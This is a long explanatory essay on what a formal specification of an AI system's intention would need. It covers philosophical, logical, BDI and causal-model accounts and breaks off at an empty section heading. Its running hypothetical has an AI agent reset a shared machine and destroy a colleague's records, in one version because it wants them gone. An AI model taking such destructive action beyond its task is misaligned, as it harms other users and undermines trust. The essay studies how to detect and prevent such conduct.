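# What a formal specification of an AI system's intention would have to contain

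## What an intention is and what it would mean to specify one

An intention is what an agent is trying to bring about and how it means to do so. Philosophers study intentions to understand what it is to act for a reason, criminal courts need them to tell murder from manslaughter, and computer scientists have been proposing formal definitions since at least 1990. Intentions now also matter in practice because AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. The operator of such a system can read in a log what it did and what resulted, but the log alone doesn't establish what the system was trying to do. Anyone who wants to state that precisely enough to check it has to decide what else to look at.

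To see the difficulty, suppose an AI agent has to finish a computing job by six o'clock on a machine that several people share. At half past five it resets the machine. The job finishes on time, but the records a colleague kept there are gone.

In version A, the machine has slowed down, and the reset fixes this but erases the records as a by-product. In version B, the disk is full, and the reset helps only because erasing the records frees the space the job needs. In version C, the machine works as in A, but the agent also wants the records gone. The agent's behaviour and the result are the same in all three versions. A and B differ in how the machine works and what the agent believes about it, while A and C differ only in what the agent wants.

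"Wants" and "believes" are shorthand for whatever in the system plays the role of a desire or a belief. Some researchers object to applying such words to AI systems at all. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) mention a warning of this kind from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and reply that a definition testable on behaviour avoids the problem.

### Intention and its neighbours

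Behaviour is the easiest related concept to distinguish from intention. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI systems that take initiative, describes behaviour as what an agent does and intent as what the behaviour is directed towards.

Outcomes are no better a guide to intention. Ward and colleagues retell an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the outcome he wanted, but he did not intend to kill the man he ran over. An agent can also intend an outcome that doesn't happen. If the job in the running example had crashed a minute before six, the agent would still have reset the machine in order to finish it.

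Desire is closer to intention, but a person can have either without the other. Many people would like to win the lottery, but as Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, it would be strange to say that someone who hasn't bought a ticket intends to win it. Conversely, *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of people who intend to exercise but don't want to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), however, philosophers largely agree that anyone who intends something wants it in a thin sense, in which trying to get something is already a sign of wanting it. Someone who exercises reluctantly wants to exercise in this sense, because they try to do it even though they don't feel like it. This is the sense that matters for the agent in version B, which may not like empty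 disks but still tries to get one.

An agent's beliefs also help determine which intention it has, though less directly. Certainty about a result does not make it an aim, so the agent in version A may be quite certain that the records will be lost without intending to lose them. But if the machine works as in A and the agent wrongly believes that the disk is full, it resets the machine in order to clear the records, which is the intention in version B. Some philosophers go further and hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, which would explain why "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds odd.

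The last neighbour, the utility function, matters most for engineers, who often have direct access to it. It assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. The agents in A and B can share a utility function that gives one point for a job finished on time, nothing otherwise, and ignores the records. Their intentions still differ, because the agent in B gets its point by erasing the records. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that earns 1 whenever the user watches and 0 otherwise. It can earn the maximum by showing what the user likes or by showing addictive material, and an engineer cannot tell from the reward alone which it will choose. For this reason, *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines an agent's epistemic state as a utility function together with a probability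 distribution over the ways the world might work.

### Three forms of intention

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished three kinds of intention, and most later writers have kept the distinction. The first is intention for the future, as when someone intends to finish an article by the end of the month. The second is intentional action, as when someone types words on purpose rather than by leaning on the keyboard. The third is the intention with which someone acts, as when a writer types in order to produce an opening sentence. The agent in the running case could show all three. At five o'clock it may already plan to reset the machine at half past. At half past it resets the machine intentionally, with the further intention of finishing the job.

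Anscombe did not think that the word "intention" simply has three meanings, and philosophers still disagree about how the three forms of intention are related. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book. This intention is for the future and has no action to explain yet, so a definition that starts from actions cannot be applied to it.

Her best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down at a pump, and in doing so pumps water, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. These all describe one act, which can be intentional under one description and not under another. Likewise, "resetting the machine", "finishing the job" and "destroying the records" are all true descriptions of one reset.

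In a variant of the example, the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. For Anscombe, this kind of answer would not make the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes the opposite view of a similar case, in which a man paid to pump keeps going after he learns of the poison. On that view, he poisons the household intentionally, although he does not intend to. People who agree entirely about what the agent in version A was after could therefore still disagree about whether it destroyed the records intentionally. Specifying the intention with which the agent acted avoids that disagreement, which seems a good reason to begin there.

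The main theories start from different forms of intention. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher, treats intentions as plans, so he mainly addresses intention for the future. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts and set the other forms aside. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, Anscombe took intentional action as prior and asked when a certain kind of "Why?" applies to it. Researchers who search neural networks for an internal state that directs behaviour are concerned with more than one form. They are closest to the orthodox view in philosophy, on which intention is a mental state that explains both intentional action and the intention with which someone acts. Lawyers, including those who doubt that AI systems have intentions at all, mostly argue about purpose, which is the intention with which someone acts. A definition that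 works for one form may not work for the others.

### The system's intention and the user's intent

Software engineers use "intent" differently, to mean what the user wants a program to do. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives that name to the automatic translation of informal requests into specifications that a machine can check. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 can fairly be read in two ways. A program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. The tool TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different results and has the user accept or reject those results. In a small study of 15 professional developers, it raised the rate at which they judged AI-written code correctly from 40% to 84%.

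This work is useful, but it addresses a different problem. Suppose someone fully formalises the user's intent in the running case as "finish by six, and leave other people's files alone". Versions A, B and C all violate that specification in the same way. If the user forgets the clause about files, all three satisfy it. In both cases the specification concerns the result, so it doesn't distinguish between the versions.

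A system can understand the user's intent without adopting it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports experiments on six language models from four families, using probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The models represented what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish more reliably than they acted on it. The probes detected the models' representation of someone else's aim, not an aim of the models' own.

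### Specification, verification and testing

A specification precisely states a property that a system either has or lacks. Verification shows that the system has the property, by proof or exhaustive check. Testing gives weaker evidence because it tries only finitely many inputs. For example, a sorting program that passes a thousand tests may fail on the next list. Lahiri also describes runtime checks, which cover every execution once the program is in use but catch an error only when it happens.

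A proof is only as good as the specification behind it. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required the output to contain only elements that occur in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. A good specification accepts correct behaviour, which Lahiri calls soundness, and rejects incorrect behaviour, which he calls completeness. The difficulty, according to Lahiri, is that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

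A definition of intention can fail in both of these ways. If it counts every foreseen result as intended, it treats A and B alike. If it counts only final goals, it misses the intention to erase the records in B, since all that agent finally wanted was a finished job. The versions of the running case can therefore be used to test a definition, though some are harder to judge than others. Hardly anyone would deny that the agent in B aimed to erase the records. C is more open to dispute because the agent wanted the records gone but might well have reset the machine for the sake of the job alone. Whether that wish counts as an intention depends on whether the definition is based on what the agent wanted or on what made it act.

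Even Lahiri's oracle is missing for intentions. The user can say what they meant, but has no special knowledge of what the agent intended, and the agent's own report is evidence that needs checking. Relating inputs to outputs is enough to specify a sorting program but not an intention, because A and C can have the same inputs and the same outputs. A specification of an intention must also refer to the agent's beliefs and preferences, or to what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

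### Causal models and interventions

Causal models can express such "had things been otherwise" claims. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Three variables are enough to describe the running case. R is 1 if the agent resets the machine, E is 1 if the records are erased, and J is 1 if the job finishes on time, and each is 0 otherwise. In version A, the reset causes both results separately, so E = R and J = R. In version B, the reset erases the records, and the erasure lets the job finish on time, so E = R and J = E.

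| What happens | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reset (R = 1) | Records gone, job on time | Records gone, job on time |
| No reset (R = 0) | Records kept, job late | Records kept, job late |
| Reset, with the records protected (R = 1, E set to 0) | Job on time | Job late |
| No reset, records erased by hand (R = 0, E set to 1) | Job late | Job on time |

Someone who only watches resets will see only the cases in the first two rows, where the versions behave the same way. The interventions in the last two rows distinguish the versions.

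Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a model of the same size for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. The lever determines both what happens to the five and what happens to the man, as the reset does in version A. In a variant called *loop*, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. His death is now a causal step toward the rescue, and the erasure plays the same role in B. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop, so they apparently care about the structure that the equations capture.

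Version C has the same equations as A, so no experiment on the machine will distinguish them. One has to add the agent's preferences, or find out how its choices would change if someone fixed the fate of the records in advance. It also matters whether the equations describe the world or the agent's beliefs about it, since Ward and colleagues allow a causal model to represent either. Louis believes that the uncle and the pedestrian are two people, and his beliefs determine his intention.

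### Ashton's seven requirements

With these tools one can write down many definitions of intention, and it helps to have something to measure them against. Ashton drew up a list of requirements from the criminal law, mainly that of England and the United States. The motive was that the law sometimes forbids an act only because of the purpose behind it. Traders may place orders and cancel them, for example, but "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them and mislead the market, is an offence. The 2021 draft had twelve requirements. The published version keeps seven, which Ward and colleagues restate:

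1. *Knowledge of causal effect.* An agent can intend only those results of its actions that it foresees.
2. *Foreseeable, not necessarily likely.* An agent can directly intend a result that it thinks improbable.
3. *Subjective judgement.* What counts is the agent's own view of what causes what and of what may happen.
4. *Independence from success.* An agent can intend a result that never comes about.
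5. *Means-end consistency.* An agent that directly intends an end also directly intends the steps it must bring about to reach it.
6. *Oblique intent.* An agent can indirectly intend a side effect that it does not want.
7. *Commitment.* An agent intends a future result of future actions only if it has a commitment to take those actions.

Several of these close loopholes. Without the second, an assassin could fire from so far away that a hit was unlikely and then deny having intended the death. The fifth reflects a 1960 English case in which the court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption still intended to corrupt a public official. Under that rule, the agent in version B directly intends to erase the records. The sixth can also cover version A if the agent knew that the records would almost certainly be erased.

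Not everyone will accept all of Ashton's list. Ward and colleagues hold that their definition meets every item except oblique intent, which they deliberately exclude because they want to capture what the agent was trying to achieve. That choice is defensible for predicting what a system will do next, but it would serve a prosecutor poorly. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been a simple report on inner states, because courts infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it to allocate blame and manage risk. If they are right, a definition that satisfies the list could still give an engineer less information than it seems to about what goes on inside the system.

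Ashton's draft also presupposes an agent that chooses among actions, predicts their results with its own causal model, and prefers some states of the world to others. It is unclear how the requirements about foresight apply to the learning algorithms Ashton calls model-free, which do not explicitly predict the results of their actions.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a different test, which measures how far a system behaves like something with intentions. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then average the scores. Nobody has yet validated the test. Agents that behave alike get the same score, so it would not distinguish versions A, B and C. A regulator could use it to identify which systems need closer supervision, but not to determine what a given system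 meant to do to the records.

Commitment is the hardest of Ashton's seven to define. Ward and colleagues say their definition captures it because the definition applies to an agent's whole policy, the rule for choosing actions based on observations, which already covers the agent's future decisions. But this only determines what the agent will do while it keeps the policy, not when it may give the policy up. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, built their formal theory around the corresponding question of when an agent may drop a goal.

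## The view that an intention is a plan the agent is committed to

Bratman's account of intention also depends on when an agent may drop a goal. Before him, many philosophers had explained intention through desire and belief alone. On their view, when someone raises an arm to hail a cab, the intention consists only of wanting a cab and believing that raising an arm is a way to get one. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) objects that people also settle on plans in advance, sometimes between options they find equally attractive. Someone with no preference between two trains may decide on the earlier one and arrange the day around it, although neither train has become more desirable. A defender of the older view could reply that the decision adds a new belief that one will take the earlier train. Bratman's case is therefore mostly indirect. He describes what intentions do in an agent's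 later reasoning and argues that ordinary desires don't do it.

Unlike desires, intentions have to fit together. A person can reasonably want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but intending to do both would be irrational. Bratman calls intentions strongly consistent if the agent could carry out all of them in a world where its beliefs are true.

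In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman illustrates other differences with a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He needs a way to get from the hotel to the airport. An afternoon limousine would work, but he has already arranged to meet a friend then, so he doesn't consider it. That leaves a cab and a bus, which he compares on speed and cost. A plan may stay incomplete for a while, but the agent must fill in the means by the time it needs them, a demand Bratman calls means-end coherence.

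People also tend not to reconsider an intention once they have formed it. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre rather than a concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering might lead to a different choice, but it takes time and may upset other arrangements. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to act on an intention that one would have abandoned if one had reconsidered it. People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider and instead rely on habits, which he judges by how well they serve the person's rational desires in the long run.

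Commitment to plans matters because agents have limited time to think. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposed a design for an artificial agent on this basis. One component proposes means to the ends in the agent's existing plans, and another looks for new opportunities. A filter then removes options that conflict with those plans, so that the agent only has to weigh the rest. An override lets conflicting options through if they are important enough. The override has to be sensitive enough that the agent doesn't keep following a plan when it should stop, but not so sensitive that the plans no longer save any thinking.

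In the running case, suppose the agent decides at 5:00 to reset the machine at 5:30. At 5:20, a colleague asks it to leave the machine running. The request conflicts with the plan, so the filter removes it from consideration unless the designers set the override to respond to requests of that kind. What happens to the records may depend more on that setting than on what the agent wants.

Planning to do something differs from trying to do it. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but each target is hard to hit, so it makes sense to try for both. If he hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally. But he cannot have intended to hit it in the planning sense, because he would also have to intend to hit the second, and the two intentions together would be inconsistent with his belief that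 he cannot hit both. An AI agent that tries two incompatible fixes at once, hoping that one will work, is in the same position. A specification based on plans could miss what such an agent is trying to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival explanation of commitment, in which someone who intends to do something is already in the process of doing it, so commitment needs no separate state of mind. Bratman's version has an advantage for someone who wants to build or check a system, because Bratman specifies what a plan has to do inside the agent.

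### Cohen and Levesque's logic

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990) formalized much of this account in logic. They accepted the roles Bratman gives to intentions but not his claim that intention is a basic state, and instead defined it in terms of beliefs and goals and how these change over time. This report uses their definitions as set out in Creel's *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005).

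The logic treats a possible world as one complete history, an endless sequence of events. Two operators describe the agent's state of mind:

(BEL x p): p is true in every history compatible with what agent x believes.

(GOAL x p): p is true in every history compatible with x's goals.

Cohen and Levesque require every history the agent chooses to be one it believes possible. Oddly, this makes sunrise a GOAL for any agent that is certain the sun will rise tomorrow, because the sun rises in every history it has chosen. The operator is closer in meaning to "true in every future the agent has accepted" than to "wanted".

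The remaining symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always from now on". (HAPPENS a) means that action a happens next, and (DONE a) means that it has just happened. A semicolon means "followed by", and a question mark turns a statement into a test, so "p?; a" is action a starting at a moment when p is true. (LATER p) is short for ¬p ∧ ◇p, which means that p is false now but will become true.

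Commitment enters with the persistent goal. An agent x has a persistent goal that p, written (P-GOAL x p), if three conditions hold together:

1. (BEL x ¬p): x believes that p is false now.
2. (GOAL x (LATER p)): in every future x has chosen, p is false now and true later.
3. (BEFORE [(BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x p)] ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))): before x stops having this goal, it will come to believe either that p will never be true or that it already is.

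An intention to perform an action is a persistent goal of a particular kind:

(INTEND1 x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x [DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a])

An agent x intends to do an action a if it has a persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing that a was about to happen. The belief condition rules out accidents, so if the agent in the running case meant to reset the machine and did so by mistyping some other command, it would not have carried out its intention.

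Agents also intend results without yet knowing how to achieve them, and Cohen and Levesque give these a separate definition:

(INTEND2 x p) ≡ (P-GOAL x ∃e (DONE x (K ∧ L)?; e; p?))

The symbol ∃ means "there is some". Read aloud, x has a persistent goal of having done something, e, that started with K and L true and ended with p true. K and L describe x's state of mind just before it does e:

K is (BEL x ∃e′ (HAPPENS x e′; p?)), which means that x believes it is about to do something or other, e′, that will bring about p.

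L is ¬(GOAL x ¬(HAPPENS x e; p?)), which means that in at least one of the futures x has chosen, x does e and p is then true.

Condition L deals with the case of Louis and his uncle. Louis believed he would bring about his uncle's death, but none of the futures he had chosen included the accident that caused it, so his intention was never carried out.

Most commitments also depend on a reason. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, include the reason as a third item, q:

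(PGOAL x p q) ≡ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] (GOAL x ◇p))

So x believes that p is false, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p is impossible, or that q no longer holds. The agent in the running case could be committed to the reset only while it has the goal of finishing the job. If the job finished early, the agent could drop the reset. Levesque and colleagues also tighten the definition of intending an action by requiring the agent to believe throughout the action that it is doing it.

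The last part of each definition concerns the agent's future. Of two agents in the same state at a given moment, one may have a persistent goal while the other doesn't, because the other will give up too early. Creel points out that an agent may be unaware of this part of the definition and so can be wrong about its own commitments. To confirm a commitment, one must know both the agent's current beliefs and goals and how it will change them, which in practice means having its program.

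### What happens to side effects

The agent in version A believes that if the job finishes on time, the records will be gone. The records are therefore gone in every future it has chosen, so their loss counts as a GOAL. Cohen and Levesque answer that this loss need not be a persistent goal, so the agent can be committed to the job without being committed to erasing the records. If it learns of a way to speed up the machine without erasing anything, it can stop expecting the erasure without first believing that the records are gone or that they can never be erased.

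Creel lists several versions of the principle that an agent committed to p must also be committed to whatever it believes p will bring about. None of them is valid in the logic, not even the version in which the agent never stops believing in the connection. For example, the agent might give up the job after deciding that it cannot finish on time. It would then drop the erasure too, while still believing that the records could be erased.

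But one history in which a principle fails is enough to make it invalid, and the principle may still hold in the history that matters. Suppose the agent in version A never hears of another method, never doubts that finishing the job means losing the records, and keeps its goal until the job is done. Until it believes the records are gone, every future it has chosen includes their erasure, so the erasure meets the definition of a persistent goal. The extra conditions in the definition of intention are unlikely to keep the erasure from counting as intended, since the agent erases the records knowingly. According to Creel, Cohen and Levesque admit that their solution is imperfect. This case suggests that it is imperfect because the definition depends on what the agent actually does with its goals, while A and B differ partly in what the agent would do if it learned something new.

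In version B the erasure is a means, so the agent ought to intend it, but the logic doesn't require this either. "If the job finishes on time, the records are gone" is true in both versions, and a logic that blocks the inference from intending the job to intending the erasure in A also blocks it in B. As Creel notes, the semantics contains no causal links between actions and results, only histories in which some things are true at some times. Under Bratman's requirement of means-end coherence, the agent in B would have to adopt the erasure as part of its plan, but the logic doesn't include that requirement unless someone adds it.

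### Objections and repairs

The best-known criticism comes from the computer scientist Munindar Singh, who found three further problems. The first concerns a theorem linking persistent goals to success. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent pursues a goal for ever, so an agent must eventually drop any persistent goal. By definition, it does so only after coming to believe that the goal has been achieved or is impossible. If the agent never believes the goal is impossible, and is always right about whether it has been achieved, then the goal must be achieved at some point. Singh applies this to the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should stand on top of Mount Everest. Someone could have this persistent goal, never believe it impossible, and always be right about whether Kohl was there. The theorem then implies that Kohl will climb Everest, without requiring either of them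 to do anything to bring it about.

Singh's second problem is that an agent cannot intend to repeat what it has just done. To have a persistent goal, the agent must believe that what it aims for is currently false. After a reset, "the machine has just been reset" is true, so if the reset doesn't help, the agent cannot immediately intend another. The third problem is that an agent with two intentions has to know in advance how the steps of its plans will alternate, which real agents rarely do.

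In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), Creel, Menzel and Ioerger keep most of the theory and repair these points. To deal with repetition, they attach an expected outcome to each intended action. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time, so the second intention is a new one. They also distinguish weak intention, a commitment to bring something about oneself, from strong intention, which adds a plan that the agent believes will work. An agent can have several weak intentions without knowing how to interleave them. Finally, to rule out endless procrastination, they assume that an agent with a persistent goal must at some point form a strong intention to achieve it, unless it comes to believe that the goal is impossible. This excludes the case in which Kohl reaches the summit without anyone having a plan.

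The repairs to the first two problems are convincing, but strong intention is too strict for some purposes. Creel and colleagues define it so that the agent allows for no future in which it fails. The long-range assassin in the example that motivates Ashton's second requirement would therefore have only a weak intention to kill, even as he pulled the trigger, so a specification meant for legal use would have to rely on the weak form. Creel and colleagues also acknowledge that their version inherits part of the side-effect problem.

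### BDI programs and commitment strategies

While logicians were debating definitions of intention, engineers were building belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, which store beliefs, goals and intentions as separate data. A BDI program repeatedly updates its beliefs, selects a plan from a library that its programmers wrote, and carries out the next step of an existing intention. One of the first, the Procedural Reasoning System, was designed to detect faults on NASA's space shuttle.

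Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, develop a logic for such agents. Like Bratman, they treat intention as a basic state, and they give it its own operator, INTEND, alongside BEL and GOAL. They also replace single histories with trees whose branches represent the choices open to the agent. Something is "optional" if it holds on at least one branch and "inevitable" if it holds on all of them.

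Rao and Georgeff use the dentist example to explain side effects. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts, but does not intend the pain. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, every future the patient has chosen is one the patient believes possible, so all of them contain pain. Rao and Georgeff instead allow the patient's intended worlds to include one with a painless filling, even though the patient believes fillings always hurt. Because the pain doesn't occur in every intended world, it is not intended. This handles version A better than the persistent goal does, since it doesn't depend on what the agent learns later. It still doesn't make the agent in version B intend the erasure.

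Treating intention as basic also leaves a designer free to choose how stubborn the agent should be. Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies, in which φ is what the agent intends to achieve and U means "until":

Blind: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ)]

Single-minded: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))]

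Open-minded: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ))]

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also give up once it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent may also give up once success is no longer among its goals. The table applies these three strategies to an agent that intends to finish the job by six.

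| What the agent learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job has finished | May drop it | May drop it | May drop it |
| The job can no longer finish by six | Keeps it | May drop it | May drop it |
| The user has cancelled the job | Keeps it | Keeps it | May drop it, if finishing is no longer a goal |
| A colleague needs the records | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it, unless its goals change |

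The last row matters most for the colleague, and none of the strategies determines its outcome. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed strategy, in which the agent is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. Such an agent would give up the job if the user cancelled it, but once it had chosen the reset as its method, it would not reconsider when a gentler one became available. An agent on a shared machine would be safer if it were open-minded about means as well.

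Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. If its beliefs are true, it will actually have succeeded. The proof relies on their assumption that no agent keeps an intention forever. As they point out, it does not use the assumption that agents act on their intentions, so it is open to the same complaint as Kohl's ascent of Everest. They then prove a more useful result about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends and keeps its beliefs about the outcome while doing so.

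Working programs don't always follow these strategies. AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI language, lets an agent drop an intention that it has neither achieved nor found impossible. An agent can also change an intention without dropping it. In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance make a lower-priority goal inactive, rather than deleting it for good, when it conflicts with other goals or with what the agent knows. An agent that learned about the records could suspend the reset and return to it once somebody had copied them.

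Beliefs and intentions also have to change together. van Zee (2020) treats an agent as committed to its intended actions for as long as they remain coherent with its beliefs, and sets out rules for revising both at once. The rules extend an established theory of how to accept new information while changing existing beliefs as little as possible. If the agent learns that the machine will be locked at half past five, it has to change its plan to reset the machine at that time, because the plan is no longer coherent with its beliefs.

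### Checking a program whose intentions are explicit

Storing intentions as data makes it possible to verify claims about them. A model checker is a program that explores every state another program can reach and reports any state that violates a given property. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed model checkers for BDI programs, in which a property can refer directly to what the agent believes and intends. In the running case, one might check this:

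□ (BEL(a reset destroys someone else's files) → ¬INTEND(reset))

The rule is that the agent must not intend to reset if it believes that doing so would destroy someone else's files. A successful check shows that the program follows this rule at every point in every run, whatever it comes to believe.

The main difficulty is the number of cases. If the agent makes three yes-or-no observations at each of five steps, there are eight possible combinations at each step and 8⁵, or 32,768, possible sequences. A fourth observation raises the number to 16⁵, or 1,048,576. Model checkers save work by recognising states they have already visited, but the numbers still grow quickly, so it is easier to check a small program that makes the decisions than a whole robot or computer system.

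Such a check can also distinguish the three versions of the running case. In version B, the agent's plan would include the step of erasing the records to free space, which would be absent in version A. In version C, the wish to get rid of the records would appear as a separate goal. Since a BDI program can record which goal led to which intention, one could look up whether that wish contributed to the reset. This record would answer the question more directly than any other evidence considered so far.

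This depends on programmers writing the plans honestly and in enough detail. If they wrote "reset the machine" as a single step in both A and B, the difference would be lost. A proof also covers only what the agent chooses given its beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes the disk holds only its own files could satisfy the property and still destroy the records.

### Agents without a labelled intention store

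The main objection to this approach is that it takes intentions as given. In the logics, the theorist stipulates what the agent intends, and in BDI programs, the programmer writes it down. A language model has no component labelled "intentions" that an engineer could compare with a formula. Some internal state of a neural network might still work like a commitment, but the logics offer no way to find such a state, and whether one exists is a question for interpretability research.

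The objection is less damaging if one treats the logic as a design. According to Creel, Cohen and Levesque intended it as a specification for building artificial agents, not a description of existing ones. An engineer can therefore keep a store of commitments outside the language model and let ordinary software manage it.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* develops a theory along these lines for AI assistants that are always present. Its starting point is that a language model may reason fluently without maintaining lasting commitments. The theory also identifies a gap in BDI, which doesn't specify when a standing intention should lead to action. For example, an assistant might receive a warning from a system at work, a run of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. It has commitments relating to all three, but these don't determine which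 to raise first or whether to interrupt at all. In the proposed design, the system weighs each situation against its commitments, its authority and its own uncertainty before deciding whether to act, ask, wait or do nothing. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether a language model would keep to commitments managed in this way.

Even a well-made external store would answer only part of the objection. The software around the model could refuse any action that doesn't serve a recorded commitment, and engineers could verify that software because it is ordinary code. But the model would still propose the actions. In version C, the entry might read "reset the machine to finish the job" even though the model proposed the reset partly to get rid of the records. Engineers could then learn from the store which intentions the system was allowed to act on, but they still wouldn't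 know the model's own reasons.

For the running case, the formula of Levesque and colleagues provides a starting point. Let r be "the agent has reset the machine". Let q be "the user still wants the job by six, the job still needs the reset, and the reset will destroy nobody else's files". The commitment clause then has two lines:

(UNTIL [(BEL x r) ∨ (BEL x □¬r) ∨ ¬(BEL x q)] (GOAL x ◇r))

□ (¬(BEL x q) → ¬(INTEND x reset))

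The first line requires the agent to keep the goal of resetting the machine until it believes it has done so, believes it never will, or no longer believes q. This sets only a minimum, because an agent that keeps the goal for longer doesn't violate it. The second line is needed to make the agent stop. It requires that whenever the agent doesn't believe q, it doesn't intend to reset.

Both lines use ¬(BEL x q) where Levesque and colleagues have (BEL x ¬q). Under their wording, an agent that had never checked whose files were on the disk could go ahead, because it would have no belief that anyone was going to lose anything. The new wording requires it to believe first that other people's files are safe. The condition that the job still needs the reset covers the deadline, because a reset after six is still possible but can no longer help.

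Under this clause, an agent that knew what the reset would do to the records could not keep its intention in version A, B or C. The colleague's files would survive without anyone having to find out which of the three intentions the agent had.

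## The view that an intended outcome is one that explains the choice

The commitment clause can protect the colleague's records before a reset. Once the records are gone, the colleague may still want to know what the agent was trying to do, but the logics behind such clauses can't distinguish the means in version B from the side effect in version A.

Causal models make the distinction possible. On this view, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome explains why the agent chose as it did. The test is to suppose that the outcome was guaranteed whatever the agent did. If some alternative would then have been at least as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were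 coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed some other way.

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses a test of this kind in a model of moral judgment. The model represents a decision as a diagram of choices, events and payoffs, finds the agent's best plan, and then deletes parts of the diagram. The intention consists of the smallest set of parts whose deletion changes the best plan. The test applies to whole plans because single actions can be misleading. In one trolley case, a switch diverts the trolley from a track with one person on it towards five people, and a second switch can then send it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch seems acceptable only if the agent intends to throw the second.

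### The smallest set of outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner restated the test for causal models and found that the simple version fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons. Suppose a bomber wants two people dead, and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other. Neither death passes the test on its own, so the simple version implies that he intends neither. Their definition therefore allows several outcomes to be guaranteed together, and it requires the set to be as small as possible to keep out irrelevant outcomes.

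An agent that does action a intends to affect the outcome variables O if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

(a) Σ Pr(M, u) · U(w[A ← a]) ≤ max Σ Pr(M, u) · U(w[A ← a′, O′ ← o′])

(b) No smaller set contained in O′ satisfies (a).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M is a causal model, and u is a context, which fixes the background factors that the model leaves unexplained. The sums run over every pair (M, u) that the agent considers possible, and Pr(M, u) is the probability it gives to that pair.
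- A is the action variable, a is the action the agent chose, and a′ is an alternative from the reference set REF(a). The maximum picks out the best of these alternatives.
- The arrow ← means "is set to", and o′ stands for the values that the variables in O′ would have if the agent did a.
- w[…] is the world that results from the settings in brackets, where a world is a complete list of values for the variables. U is the utility of that world to the agent.

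The left side of (a) is what the agent expects to gain from a. The right side is the most it could expect to gain from an alternative if the outcomes in O′ were the same as they would have been under a. Pr and U together make up the agent's epistemic state.

### The running case in numbers

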